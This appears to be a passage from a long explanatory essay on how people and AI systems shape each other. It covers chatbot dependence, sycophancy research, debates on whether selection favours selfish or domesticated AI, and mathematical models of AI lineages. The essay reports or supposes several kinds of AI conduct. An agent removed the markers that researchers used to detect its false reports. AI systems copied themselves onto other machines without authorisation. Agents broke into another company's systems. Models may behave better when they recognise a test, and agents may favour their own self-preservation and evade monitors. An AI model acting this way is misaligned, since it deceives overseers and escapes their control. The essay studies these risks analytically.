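Outages are a useful test of dependence because workers don't choose when they happen. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. When the software went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts their experience with that of Bastani's students. The agents could read a good reply, send it to a real customer and see how it went. But most outages are short, so they are weak evidence of how people would manage without AI for a year.

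Some people find even a short interruption distressing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. In the most dependent conversations, people asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. The team examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, and in about a quarter of them the person seemed to have no other support.

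Sharma and colleagues mainly studied whether conversations could lead people to false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions they would regret. Severe cases were rare. Claude confirmed delusions or gave people invented information in about one conversation in 1,300. In about one in 5,500, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message Claude had written and regretting it. Moderate or severe risks of all three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

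These rates are rough. The team reports that the AI classifier was within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and users of other chatbots may behave differently.

The study can't show whether AI made anyone dependent, because it looked at each conversation separately and lonely people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. It also doesn't count every lost skill as a harm, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is still in control of their life.

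Experiments on flattery come closer to showing a cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied 1,604 people in two experiments on personal conflicts. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they actually returned to the AI.

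### Skills that nobody teaches

A skill can disappear from a profession even if nobody who has it forgets it. Suppose 5% of a hospital's doctors retire each year, and their replacements learn to read scans only with AI. After ten years, about 60% of the doctors can still read a scan unaided, and after thirty years, about 21%. As long as the AI works, the hospital's results may not change.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this blind spot the "stock-formation gap". Employers and statistical agencies can easily see how people use the skills they already have, but have much less information about whether newcomers are acquiring them. A trial can test one person in an hour, but to study a generation, researchers would have to give the same exam without AI to people at the same stage of training for many years, and compare places that adopted AI at different times.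 Cosyn and Kurd-Misto's records are a start, but they cover less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

People could also lose the inherited capacity to learn a skill. Nobody has measured this. Such a loss would require many generations in which people with less of that capacity had at least as many children as everyone else.

Only a loss of inherited capacity would pass to descendants, as gene loss does in microbes. People can relearn a skill they stopped practising or teaching, as long as a few experts or good records remain.

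### The feedback loop

People's behaviour also influences the AI systems they use. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which people's choices produce the data that train AI systems, and the systems then influence what people choose next. For example, a video site might recommend more cooking videos to someone who watched one. If that person comes to like cooking videos more, the new data will lead the site to recommend even more of them.

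There is evidence for each half of the loop. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. In the other direction, Cheng's experiments show that a chatbot's style can change whether people want to use it again. But these studies had different participants, so they don't show that one effect contributes to the other.

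Even if AI changes its users and they change it in turn, the changes may level off. Suppose a chatbot gives full answers instead of hints in half of its replies, and users' ratings lead its developer to raise that share by 10 percentage points. If users get used to this and their new ratings raise the share by another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on, it settles at 70%. If each increase instead caused another of the same size, the chatbot would eventually give only full answers. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

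An AI company could test how strongly chatbots and their users shape each other. It could randomly assign volunteers to separate groups, start half of the groups with a chatbot that mostly gives hints and the rest with one that mostly gives answers, and retrain each chatbot only on its own group's ratings. If this feedback loop is strong, the groups should drift further apart with each round of retraining. If people's preferences are fairly stable, the chatbots should become more alike.

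## Observations of AI systems: who selects them, and for what

People decide which AI systems persist partly by rating them. Developers also choose which models to release, customers choose which to pay for, and programmers choose which to copy and modify. Biologists and philosophers agree this is a kind of selection but disagree about what it will produce. Some expect AI that spreads at people's expense, as a parasite does, while others expect AI more like a domesticated animal, such as a dog.

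In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions that evolution by natural selection requires: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some kinds must leave more successors than others. None of these conditions requires genes. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives web browsers as an example. Each version of a browser resembled the last, users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft eventually switched to one built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

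### How AI systems reproduce

A trained model is a file of weights that a company can load onto thousands of machines. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the company cannot recall it.

AI systems inherit traits in several ways. Developers often start a new model from an old one's weights, or use distillation to train it on an old one's outputs. Even a model they train from scratch usually gets its design and much of its training data from its predecessors. People also copy agent templates, the sets of instructions, tools and stored memories that turn a model into an agent. They can move the same template from one company's model to another's.

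In living things, new variants begin with errors in copying DNA. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most variation in AI is deliberate. Developers change the training data, train a model further for a particular task, merge the weights of two models or rewrite an agent's instructions. *The Selfish Machine* points out that companies also borrow improvements from one another. This makes AI's family tree tangled, more like that of gene-swapping bacteria than that of mammals.

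Different people select AI systems at different stages, and they want different things.

| Who selects | What they choose between | What they tend to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Developers during training | Versions of one model | High scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and from human raters |
| Companies before release | Finished models | Ability, low running costs and acceptable results on safety tests |
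| Customers | Rival products | Usefulness, low prices and pleasant conversation |
| People who modify open-weight models | Altered and merged versions | Whatever they need, which may include fewer refusals |
| Criminals | Models and agent templates | Skill at fraud or hacking |

An AI lineage can spread quickly without being good for its users. Suppose two versions of an open-weight model start with the same number of copies, and one grows by 20% a month and the other by 10%. After a year, the faster one accounts for about 74% of all copies. It could have spread faster because it gives better advice or because it is harder to stop using.

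### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A liver fluke is selfish in this sense when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

Dishonest AI systems, and ones that are hard to remove, can spread even if nobody wants them. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. If it seldom gets caught, its company grows and others copy the agent. Self-preservation can be favored in a similar way, because a business can easily drop an agent that does one separate job but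 will keep one that its daily operations depend on.

Hendrycks did not think human control of breeding would prevent this. A developer who selects against selfishness may end up with a less competitive product, and others can still build the selfish version. He treated nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection because competition largely determines the choices people make. He also argued that competition had already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, but developers later gave up that transparency for the greater ability of deep learning.

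Hendrycks doubted that symbiosis would protect people for long. One of his proposals was a coalition of AI systems that would restrain any single system that tried to seize power. To keep the coalition from turning against people, its members would have to depend on them, but he thought people would have little to offer advanced AI. He acknowledged that unequal symbioses exist in nature. The algae inside some corals, for example, give their hosts up to 90% of the organic material they make. But he expected AI systems to work more efficiently without people, so evolution would favour those that got around any dependence people had built in.

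Hendrycks expects the return share *s* to fall to zero in the rule that selection favors helping when *s* × *b* > *c*. Selection would then act against any help to people that reduced an AI lineage's own spread. But as long as people decide which systems to copy, they can reward a lineage with more copies, which matter most to its fitness. His pessimism about symbiosis therefore depends on AI first gaining control of its own reproduction, much as Butler's hope for kind machines depended on their never gaining it.

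### The case for domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* in 2025. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Hendrycks relies on this broad meaning of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then predicts its traits from evolution in the wild, where nobody plans which animals breed. Dog breeders often killed or refused to breed dogs that bit people, so in many breeds the fittest dogs were meek.

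To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich use the "Darwinian spaces" of Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, who places evolving populations on several scales instead of asking only whether natural selection applies to them. The scales include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. The scale that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Bacteria that evolve drug resistance are at one end, because no foresight guides the process. AI is much closer to the other end, because engineers plan large changes and can reject a model for what they expect it to do.

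Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition necessarily makes a technology dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust, regulators set standards and courts award damages. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They also accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous if, for example, an army bred it to kill.

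This is a good reply to the claim that selection by itself makes AI selfish. The comparison with airlines is weaker, because everyone notices a plane crash and no passenger wants one, but people may like a harmful trait in a chatbot, as Cheng's experiments on flattery found. Foresight also doesn't prevent side effects. Chicken breeders planned for fast growth and got lameness as well. Human selection protects people only from traits that the selectors can detect, want to remove and have the means to remove.

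### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two ways in which AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and what succeeds depends on that environment and the other systems in it.

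Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had designed either and the programs were far too simple to have motives. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates much more intelligent hosts. Müller and colleagues therefore think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

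Boudry and Friederich's domestication corresponds to the breeder scenario, but Müller and colleagues do not find it reassuring. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as the taste of their milk. Developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other animals. Continued selection for intelligence might eventually produce AI that people cannot control.

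Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That is true, but skill at chess doesn't help a system escape from a computer. Developers now select AI systems for writing code and carrying out long plans, which could help a system evade control if anything led it to try. Boudry's stronger argument is that being able to evade control doesn't give a system a reason to try. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from deliberate design or thousands of generations of blind selection.

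Many AI researchers expect self-preservation to emerge in any sufficiently capable system that pursues a goal, because a system can't achieve much once someone has switched it off. Boudry rejects this argument in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), saying it relies on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas evolution is known to produce selfish creatures. If the researchers are right, however, breeders could get self-preserving AI just by selecting for success at long tasks.

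### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder controls AI. A company may select a model for docility, but social media platforms may then favour versions that keep people watching, and criminals may favour versions that get past security filters. All of them can make and copy their own variants of open-weight models.

Boudry replies that selection by many different people still counts as breeding. Thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the old varieties of crops and dogs without a central programme. He thinks such diversity among breeders makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards the same selfish type. If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's aims, much as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted to sell more of them.

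He is right that this is not blind evolution, but someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent AI is no better off because a person selected it. The domestication model describes who controls an AI's reproduction, and the people the AI harms may have no control over it. Having many breeders also makes it harder to ban a dangerous trait, because the trait can spread if even one of them breaks the ban.

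### Why imperfect control can backfire

If AI systems reproduced without permission, deleting them could leave a population that is harder to delete. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose 100 of a million unauthorised copies can hide. Each sweep by security companies deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The hidden type makes up 0.01% of copies at the start, about 0.5% after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three.

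The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three researchers therefore want complete central control of AI reproduction. There is also a case for acting early, even with imperfect tools. If only 20 copies exist and none can hide, a sweep with a 99% chance of catching each one has an 82% chance of eliminating them all, which would stop their evolution.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He argues that hackers have written computer viruses for decades, including some that change their own code, and defenders have kept up well enough to avoid disaster. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that people would have well-behaved AI to help them hunt feral AI. The history of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, but most of those viruses could not generate new attacks on their own. A parasite that kills all its hosts can no longer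 reproduce, but this would restrain feral AI only while it needed people.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for the same journal in July 2026, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI was to uncontrolled evolution. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding could go wrong even if people kept control of it. Nobody can predict a complex model's behaviour from its weights, so developers have to judge it by its behaviour in tests, which can miss rare failures.

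Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the model then handles 100 million conversations a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a company can release a faulty model to millions of people at once, while a dangerous puppy can bite only the people near it. Unlike a puppy, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

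The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think AI that deceives people could gain influence over them, and might use that influence to get the means to reproduce. Boudry argues that a moth's false eyespots are deceptive in the biological sense because moths with better eyespots leave more offspring. He thinks a chatbot that writes something deceptive is imitating the human text it learned from, and that its future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. He adds that when AI companies find deception, they select against it by retraining their models.

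Boudry's distinction is useful for knowing what to look for. Deception would evolve in AI if more deceptive versions left more successors and passed the trait on. But he goes too far in denying that AI's spread depends on what people believe, because users' ratings influence training. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that such training could reward AI for telling people what they want to hear.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

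The clearest demonstration came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users' bad ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The new version had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

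This supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because a trait that pleased users at their own expense became stronger without anyone at OpenAI intending it. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because OpenAI, the breeder in this case, noticed the problem and removed the version within days. However, the flattery was so blatant that users mocked it online. A milder version might have got equally good ratings without attracting attention, leaving OpenAI no reason to withdraw it.

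### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Hendrycks had also predicted that people would become attached to charming AI systems and be outraged at proposals to destroy them. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

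Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Evolution also requires successors to inherit the trait that aided survival. GPT-5 did to some extent, since OpenAI responded to the protests by making it warmer. GPT-4o didn't have to want to survive for this to happen, just as a spaniel doesn't have to want to look appealing for people to breed it for its looks.

But OpenAI still decided when to retire GPT-4o, because it had never published the weights. If it had, the campaigners could have kept the model running for as long as someone paid for the computers. A company can therefore domesticate a model much more completely if it keeps the weights private.

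### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to AI that breeds itself. It picks a parent from an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce a modified version of its code, and tests the offspring on programming problems. Offspring that work join the archive and can become parents. Since the agents are programs that edit code, an improvement can also make them better at producing the next generation.

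Müller and colleagues regard this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the tests, mainly a set of real software bugs and a set of coding exercises. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends largely on its scores, so this is still breeding, even though AI produces the variation.

Tests set by people do not guarantee the traits people want, though. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce how often an agent falsely reported having used a tool. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports. They were running the program in isolation, and they noticed the change because they were checking the agent's code.

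AI is also beginning to help produce commercial models. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes coding agents that change the software they will later work on, and AI-assisted improvements to the systems that train the next models. It compares this to niche construction, in which animals alter their own surroundings, as beavers do by building dams. People can still choose which model to release, but they have less control if they rely on AI to design the candidates, run the tests and interpret the results.

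In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in is evidence that the domestication of AI is incomplete.

### From a copy to a population

An agent that escapes control once has not necessarily begun to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five things to check: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether its memories or code persist in those copies, whether anything modifies them, whether some versions do better than others, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as web browsers and rented servers. All five have to work together before a system can become a lineage of its own.

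People already provide most of these separately. Agents have memories and internet access, programmers modify them, and the market favours some over others. The missing part is reproduction that continues without people arranging it. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies on other machines. Müller and colleagues accepted that these abilities had not evolved, but argued that the abilities could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

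Copying is much easier than keeping a population going. Each copy needs a computer, which someone must be paying for or not know is in use. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies are running and their number falls by 10% a month, net of new copies. After four years, about six are left. If their number instead grows by 10% a month, there are about 97,000. An experiment that ends after a successful copy can't show whether the population would shrink or grow on the open internet, where owners patch their machines and cut off intruders.

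Researchers could test this more directly in a large isolated network where defenders delete copies and repair security flaws. They would have to measure whether the average copy leaves at least one lasting successor, and whether later generations inherit changes that help them survive. So far, all observed selection in deployed AI has come from people, including developers, customers, hobbyists and criminals, who often want incompatible things. Nobody has reported a population of AI systems that sustains itself without human support.

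## Mathematical models of humans and AI evolving together

As long as AI systems depend on people to keep going, people have some power over which systems spread. Samuel Butler thought this dependence would be enough to make machines kind. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao of MIT's business school published a model of when dependence has this effect. They conclude that it helps only if people can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones and give more to the helpful ones.

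### Helping as insurance

The individuals in the model are AI instances. Each is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either puts everything it earns into making more copies or spends a share *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. The policy determines what fraction of the lineage's instances provide the service.

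In an ordinary cycle, helping only reduces the number of copies an AI instance leaves. If *c* is 0.10, helpful instances leave 90 copies for every 100 that unhelpful ones leave. The help may make people richer and better able to support AI, but rival lineages share that gain without helping, which is the usual free-rider problem.

Failures can make helping worthwhile for an AI lineage. Copies of an AI model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault, power shortage or shutdown can stop all of them at once. In the mathematical model, this happens with probability *p* in each cycle, and the instances then need restoring. If people mostly restore the helpful ones, a lineage without helpers may not survive.

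Suppose *p* is 0.02, so a failure comes once in 50 cycles on average, and *c* is 0.10. Suppose also that people restore every helpful instance and no others, and that AI cannot repair itself. The table shows five lineages that start at the same size and go through 49 ordinary cycles and then a failure. Sizes are relative to the size of the never-helping lineage just before the failure.

| Share of instances that help | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
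|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The lineage in which a fifth of instances help does best. Helping lowers its growth by 2% in each ordinary cycle, but a fifth of its instances survive the failure. Growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so fast growth beforehand can't make up for losing every instance. In Jaenike's mathematical model of insects, rare but deadly outbreaks of a parasite helped preserve a protective bacterium in a similar way. The AI systems don't have to plan any of this or care about people.

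### How much help selection favours

Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the case in which people restore AI after failures but give no rewards in ordinary cycles:

helpful share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/*r*.

Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. People's accuracy is *s*, meaning that they restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between these probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 1 if people never make a mistake. If they choose at random, *r* is 0, the formula no longer applies, and selection favours no help. The AI's capacity to restore itself is *a*, and the capacity that people add is *h*.

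The ratio *p*/*c* is the value of helping as insurance, which is high when failures are common and helping takes little effort. The formula then subtracts one amount for human mistakes, because an unhelpful instance that people restore gets the same protection without helping, and another for self-repair, which makes human help less necessary.

With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, perfect accuracy and no self-repair give a helpful share of 0.20, as in the table. If AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the share falls to about 0.10. It reaches zero when *a*/*h* is about 0.20, even though people are still five times better than AI at restoring it. Without self-repair, accuracy must exceed about 0.855 for any help to evolve.

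| Accuracy | No self-repair | *a*/*h* = 0.05 | *a*/*h* = 0.10 | *a*/*h* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An accuracy of 95% or an *a*/*h* of 0.10 would on its own leave at least half of the original help, but together they leave less than a fifth.

Rewards in ordinary cycles can do much more than restoration. Suppose people give instances they judge helpful an extra reward *B*, measured as a share of what an unhelpful instance normally earns. Selection then favours help from every instance if *r* × *B* is at least *c*. At 95% accuracy, a reward of just over 11% is enough, however rare failures are. This condition has the same form as the biological rule for costly help, with accuracy replacing the share of the benefit that returns to the helper.

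This is closer to how people support AI today, since customers pay for it continuously, not only after a disaster. But they pay for what they like, and users in a small trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. If people often reward systems that harm them, accuracy is low, and even generous payments won't favour helpful ones.

### Self-repair, dilution and the cost of checking

A lineage can insure itself by helping people or by investing in backups and automatic recovery. If *h* is 1 and people judge perfectly, each unit of output spent on helping yields 10 units of restoration. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than 10, selection favours self-repair and help drops abruptly to zero. The lineage still spends 2% of its output on insurance, but all of it goes to self-repair. If people judge with 95% accuracy, the switch comes at 9 units, so their mistakes make them easier to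 replace.

Growth in the number of AI instances can end the arrangement even if AI gets no better at repairing itself. If people can restore only a fixed total, doubling the number of instances halves the help each one receives and doubles *a*/*h*. If *a*/*h* starts at 0.05 and accuracy is perfect, the helpful share falls from 15% to 10% after one doubling and to almost nothing after two. The loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures reduce the number of instances again, and help may return.

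Dilution also depends on the kind of help. Engineers can rebuild only a limited number of data centres in a month, but one software patch can repair every copy of an AI model. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as scarce in one version of their mathematical model and as freely shareable in another.

People must also keep putting effort into accuracy, because somebody has to test the systems and withhold support from the bad ones. In the example without self-repair, about 71% of people would have to do this perfectly before selection favoured any help, if everyone else supported AI systems at random.

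Checking is a public good if everyone benefits equally from helpful AI whether or not they check. In that case, people in the model who check leave fewer descendants than those who don't, so checking dies out and so does the help. A fig tree that drops a bad fig can use the resources it saves, but a customer who investigates an AI company mostly benefits other people.

Checking can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit. A hospital that tests its own diagnostic software, for example, gets better software. Even then, enough people must check at the start, because one careful customer among thousands hardly affects which systems spread. Above a critical number, more checking produces more helpful AI, which makes checking more worthwhile. The critical number falls as AI becomes more important in people's lives, so the outcome can depend on whether that happens before too many people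 stop checking.

Lo and Zhao also apply the insurance argument to people, asking how many would keep the ability to manage without AI. Suppose AI fails badly in 0.2% of cycles and a human generation lasts 50 cycles, so about one generation in ten sees a failure. If staying independent reduces a person's reproduction by 30%, selection favours independence in about 32% of people. If AI becomes twice as reliable, this falls to about 16%. The calculation makes the extreme assumption that people who rely on AI leave no descendants when it fails, and a milder penalty would preserve even less independence.

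### Why some help may not be enough

Selection favours the share of helpful instances that makes an AI lineage grow fastest. That share may be smaller than people need to survive, so they could die out even while some instances help them. In the model, helpful instances increase human population growth and unhelpful ones reduce it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If this influence has no limit, people survive only if the good that AI does outweighs the harm. When 20% of instances help, each helpful one must do more than four times as much good as each unhelpful one does harm. If the two effects are equally strong, at least half of the instances must help.

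In the model, AI can drive people to extinction only if it can outgrow the human population without human help. If AI cannot repair itself, a fall in human numbers leaves fewer people to restore it. Each failure then destroys more of the AI population, so AI does less harm and people recover, even if most of the AI is unhelpful. AI that depends fully on people can still cause repeated declines in their numbers, though. In one simulation, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

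Chance can decide the outcome if AI can repair itself and people's capacity to restore it grows with their numbers. Lo and Zhao show two simulations with the same starting point, in which people need at least 32% of AI instances to help. In one, five failures in the first human generation held AI back. People became more numerous and better able to restore AI, and the share of instances that helped passed 32% by the fourth generation. In the other, AI had only one early failure and grew too fast, and the human population declined towards zero. The share that helped reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

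To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values, all without self-repair or ordinary rewards. Enough instances helped in only 2.4% of them. Making one condition more favourable, for example by making helping less burdensome or people more accurate, raised this to between 5.5 and 20.1%. Adding a reward of 20% in ordinary cycles raised it to 36.4%. The ranges were illustrative guesses, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, but they do suggest that people should not count on restoration alone.

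Lo and Zhao also find that direct human control over which systems get copied can favour helpful AI but cannot guarantee it, and that the effects may not last.

### What the results assume

The insurance argument works only if some instances of a lineage help while others don't, so the main model assumes that instances act independently. But copies of one model have the same weights and may well behave alike. If all of them did the same thing in each cycle, selection would favour either always helping or never helping. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, always helping would be favoured only if accuracy exceeded about 0.994, or, with perfect accuracy, if *a*/*h* stayed below about 0.006. The limit is so low because, as the first table shows, a lineage that always helps is only 0.57% as large after 49 ordinary cycles as one that never does. The unhelpful lineage therefore ends up larger if it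 can save just 0.6% of itself.

Real systems are probably somewhere in between. Two copies of a chatbot would give similar answers to the same question, but they may behave differently because they have different users. The thresholds of 0.855 and 0.20 are therefore optimistic for any lineage whose copies behave alike.

The model also treats each lineage's policy as fixed, so the population changes only when some lineages outgrow others, which can be very slow. In simulations that started with mostly helpful AI, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach its long-run share of helpful AI. At two cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Developers retrain models much faster, and they can change a lineage's policy without waiting for a rival lineage to replace it.

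A companion paper, Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares selection among fixed policies with two other processes. In one, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the other, self-directed search, they also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, self-directed search is the fastest of the three and selection among fixed policies the slowest. But if the tests don't measure what is useful to people, more search brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its test scores keep improving. AI could therefore become more or less helpful much sooner than the fixed-policy model predicts.

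The model represents people more crudely. It measures their response to AI by the number of descendants they leave, and it assumes that people who check AI pass the habit on by inheritance. In practice, a government can tax everyone and hire inspectors, which is the usual way to pay for a public good. The free-rider problem then becomes a political one, which voters could solve or make worse within a few years. Counting descendants also leaves out people's welfare.

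Even a failure is hard to match to a real event. A failure in the model destroys every instance that nobody restores, so an ordinary outage doesn't count. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of such events from which to estimate *p*. The best helpful share also depends on the length of a cycle. If developers released AI models twice as often, the chance of a failure in each cycle would halve. With *c* still at 0.10, the best helpful share in the example would fall from 20% to 10%.

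### Accuracy and self-repair in 2026

Nobody has measured *s*, *a* or *h* for real AI, but several reports from 2026 are relevant to them. Accuracy depends on how well people can audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers these tasks.

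Developers typically monitor an AI agent with another AI system, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, based on pre-release tests of models. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

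People have to act on what monitors find to keep *s* high, so better monitors alone would not be enough. A company might restore a harmful AI system because it makes money. Suppose monitors classify systems correctly 95% of the time, and institutions follow the classification 90% of the time. Accuracy, as the mathematical model defines it, is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, just above the threshold of 0.855. In the example, about 1% of instances would help.

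For self-repair, the closest figures are about AI that helps build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development its model, Claude, does. According to a Chinese news report on the estimate, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

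Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks, using one Claude model to study how they were done and another to grade Claude's part in them. Outsiders can check little of this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

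Leading research under supervision is very different from recovering after a shared failure, which could require new chips, electricity, money and legal permission. The 0.26 figure therefore can't be used as *a*/*h* in the formula to conclude that helpfulness is doomed. It is more relevant to how productive investment in self-repair might become, since AI that does more of the research could find ways to do without people that require less investment.

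Human attention is already scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week for further checks, and that about 50 reach a human reviewer, or one in 2,000. If ten times as many were flagged and the number of reviews stayed the same, people would review one in 20,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review of code as the new bottleneck at the company. Too few reviewers would mainly reduce people's accuracy, whereas the dilution in the model reduces their capacity to restore AI.

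### Chakraborty's model of stability

Lo and Zhao study which AI lineages outgrow their rivals. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (April 2026) studies when a society of people and AI systems settles into a stable state. The model gives each person and AI system scores for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI system another score for how freely it develops. Scores rise when people and AI systems supply what the other side needs. Governance, conflict and natural limits hold the scores down.

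A pair with one score each shows how the equations work. Let *x* be the person's score and *y* the AI's:

change in *x* = *b* − *d* × *x* + *w* × *y*

change in *y* = *b* − *d* × *y* + *w* × *x*.

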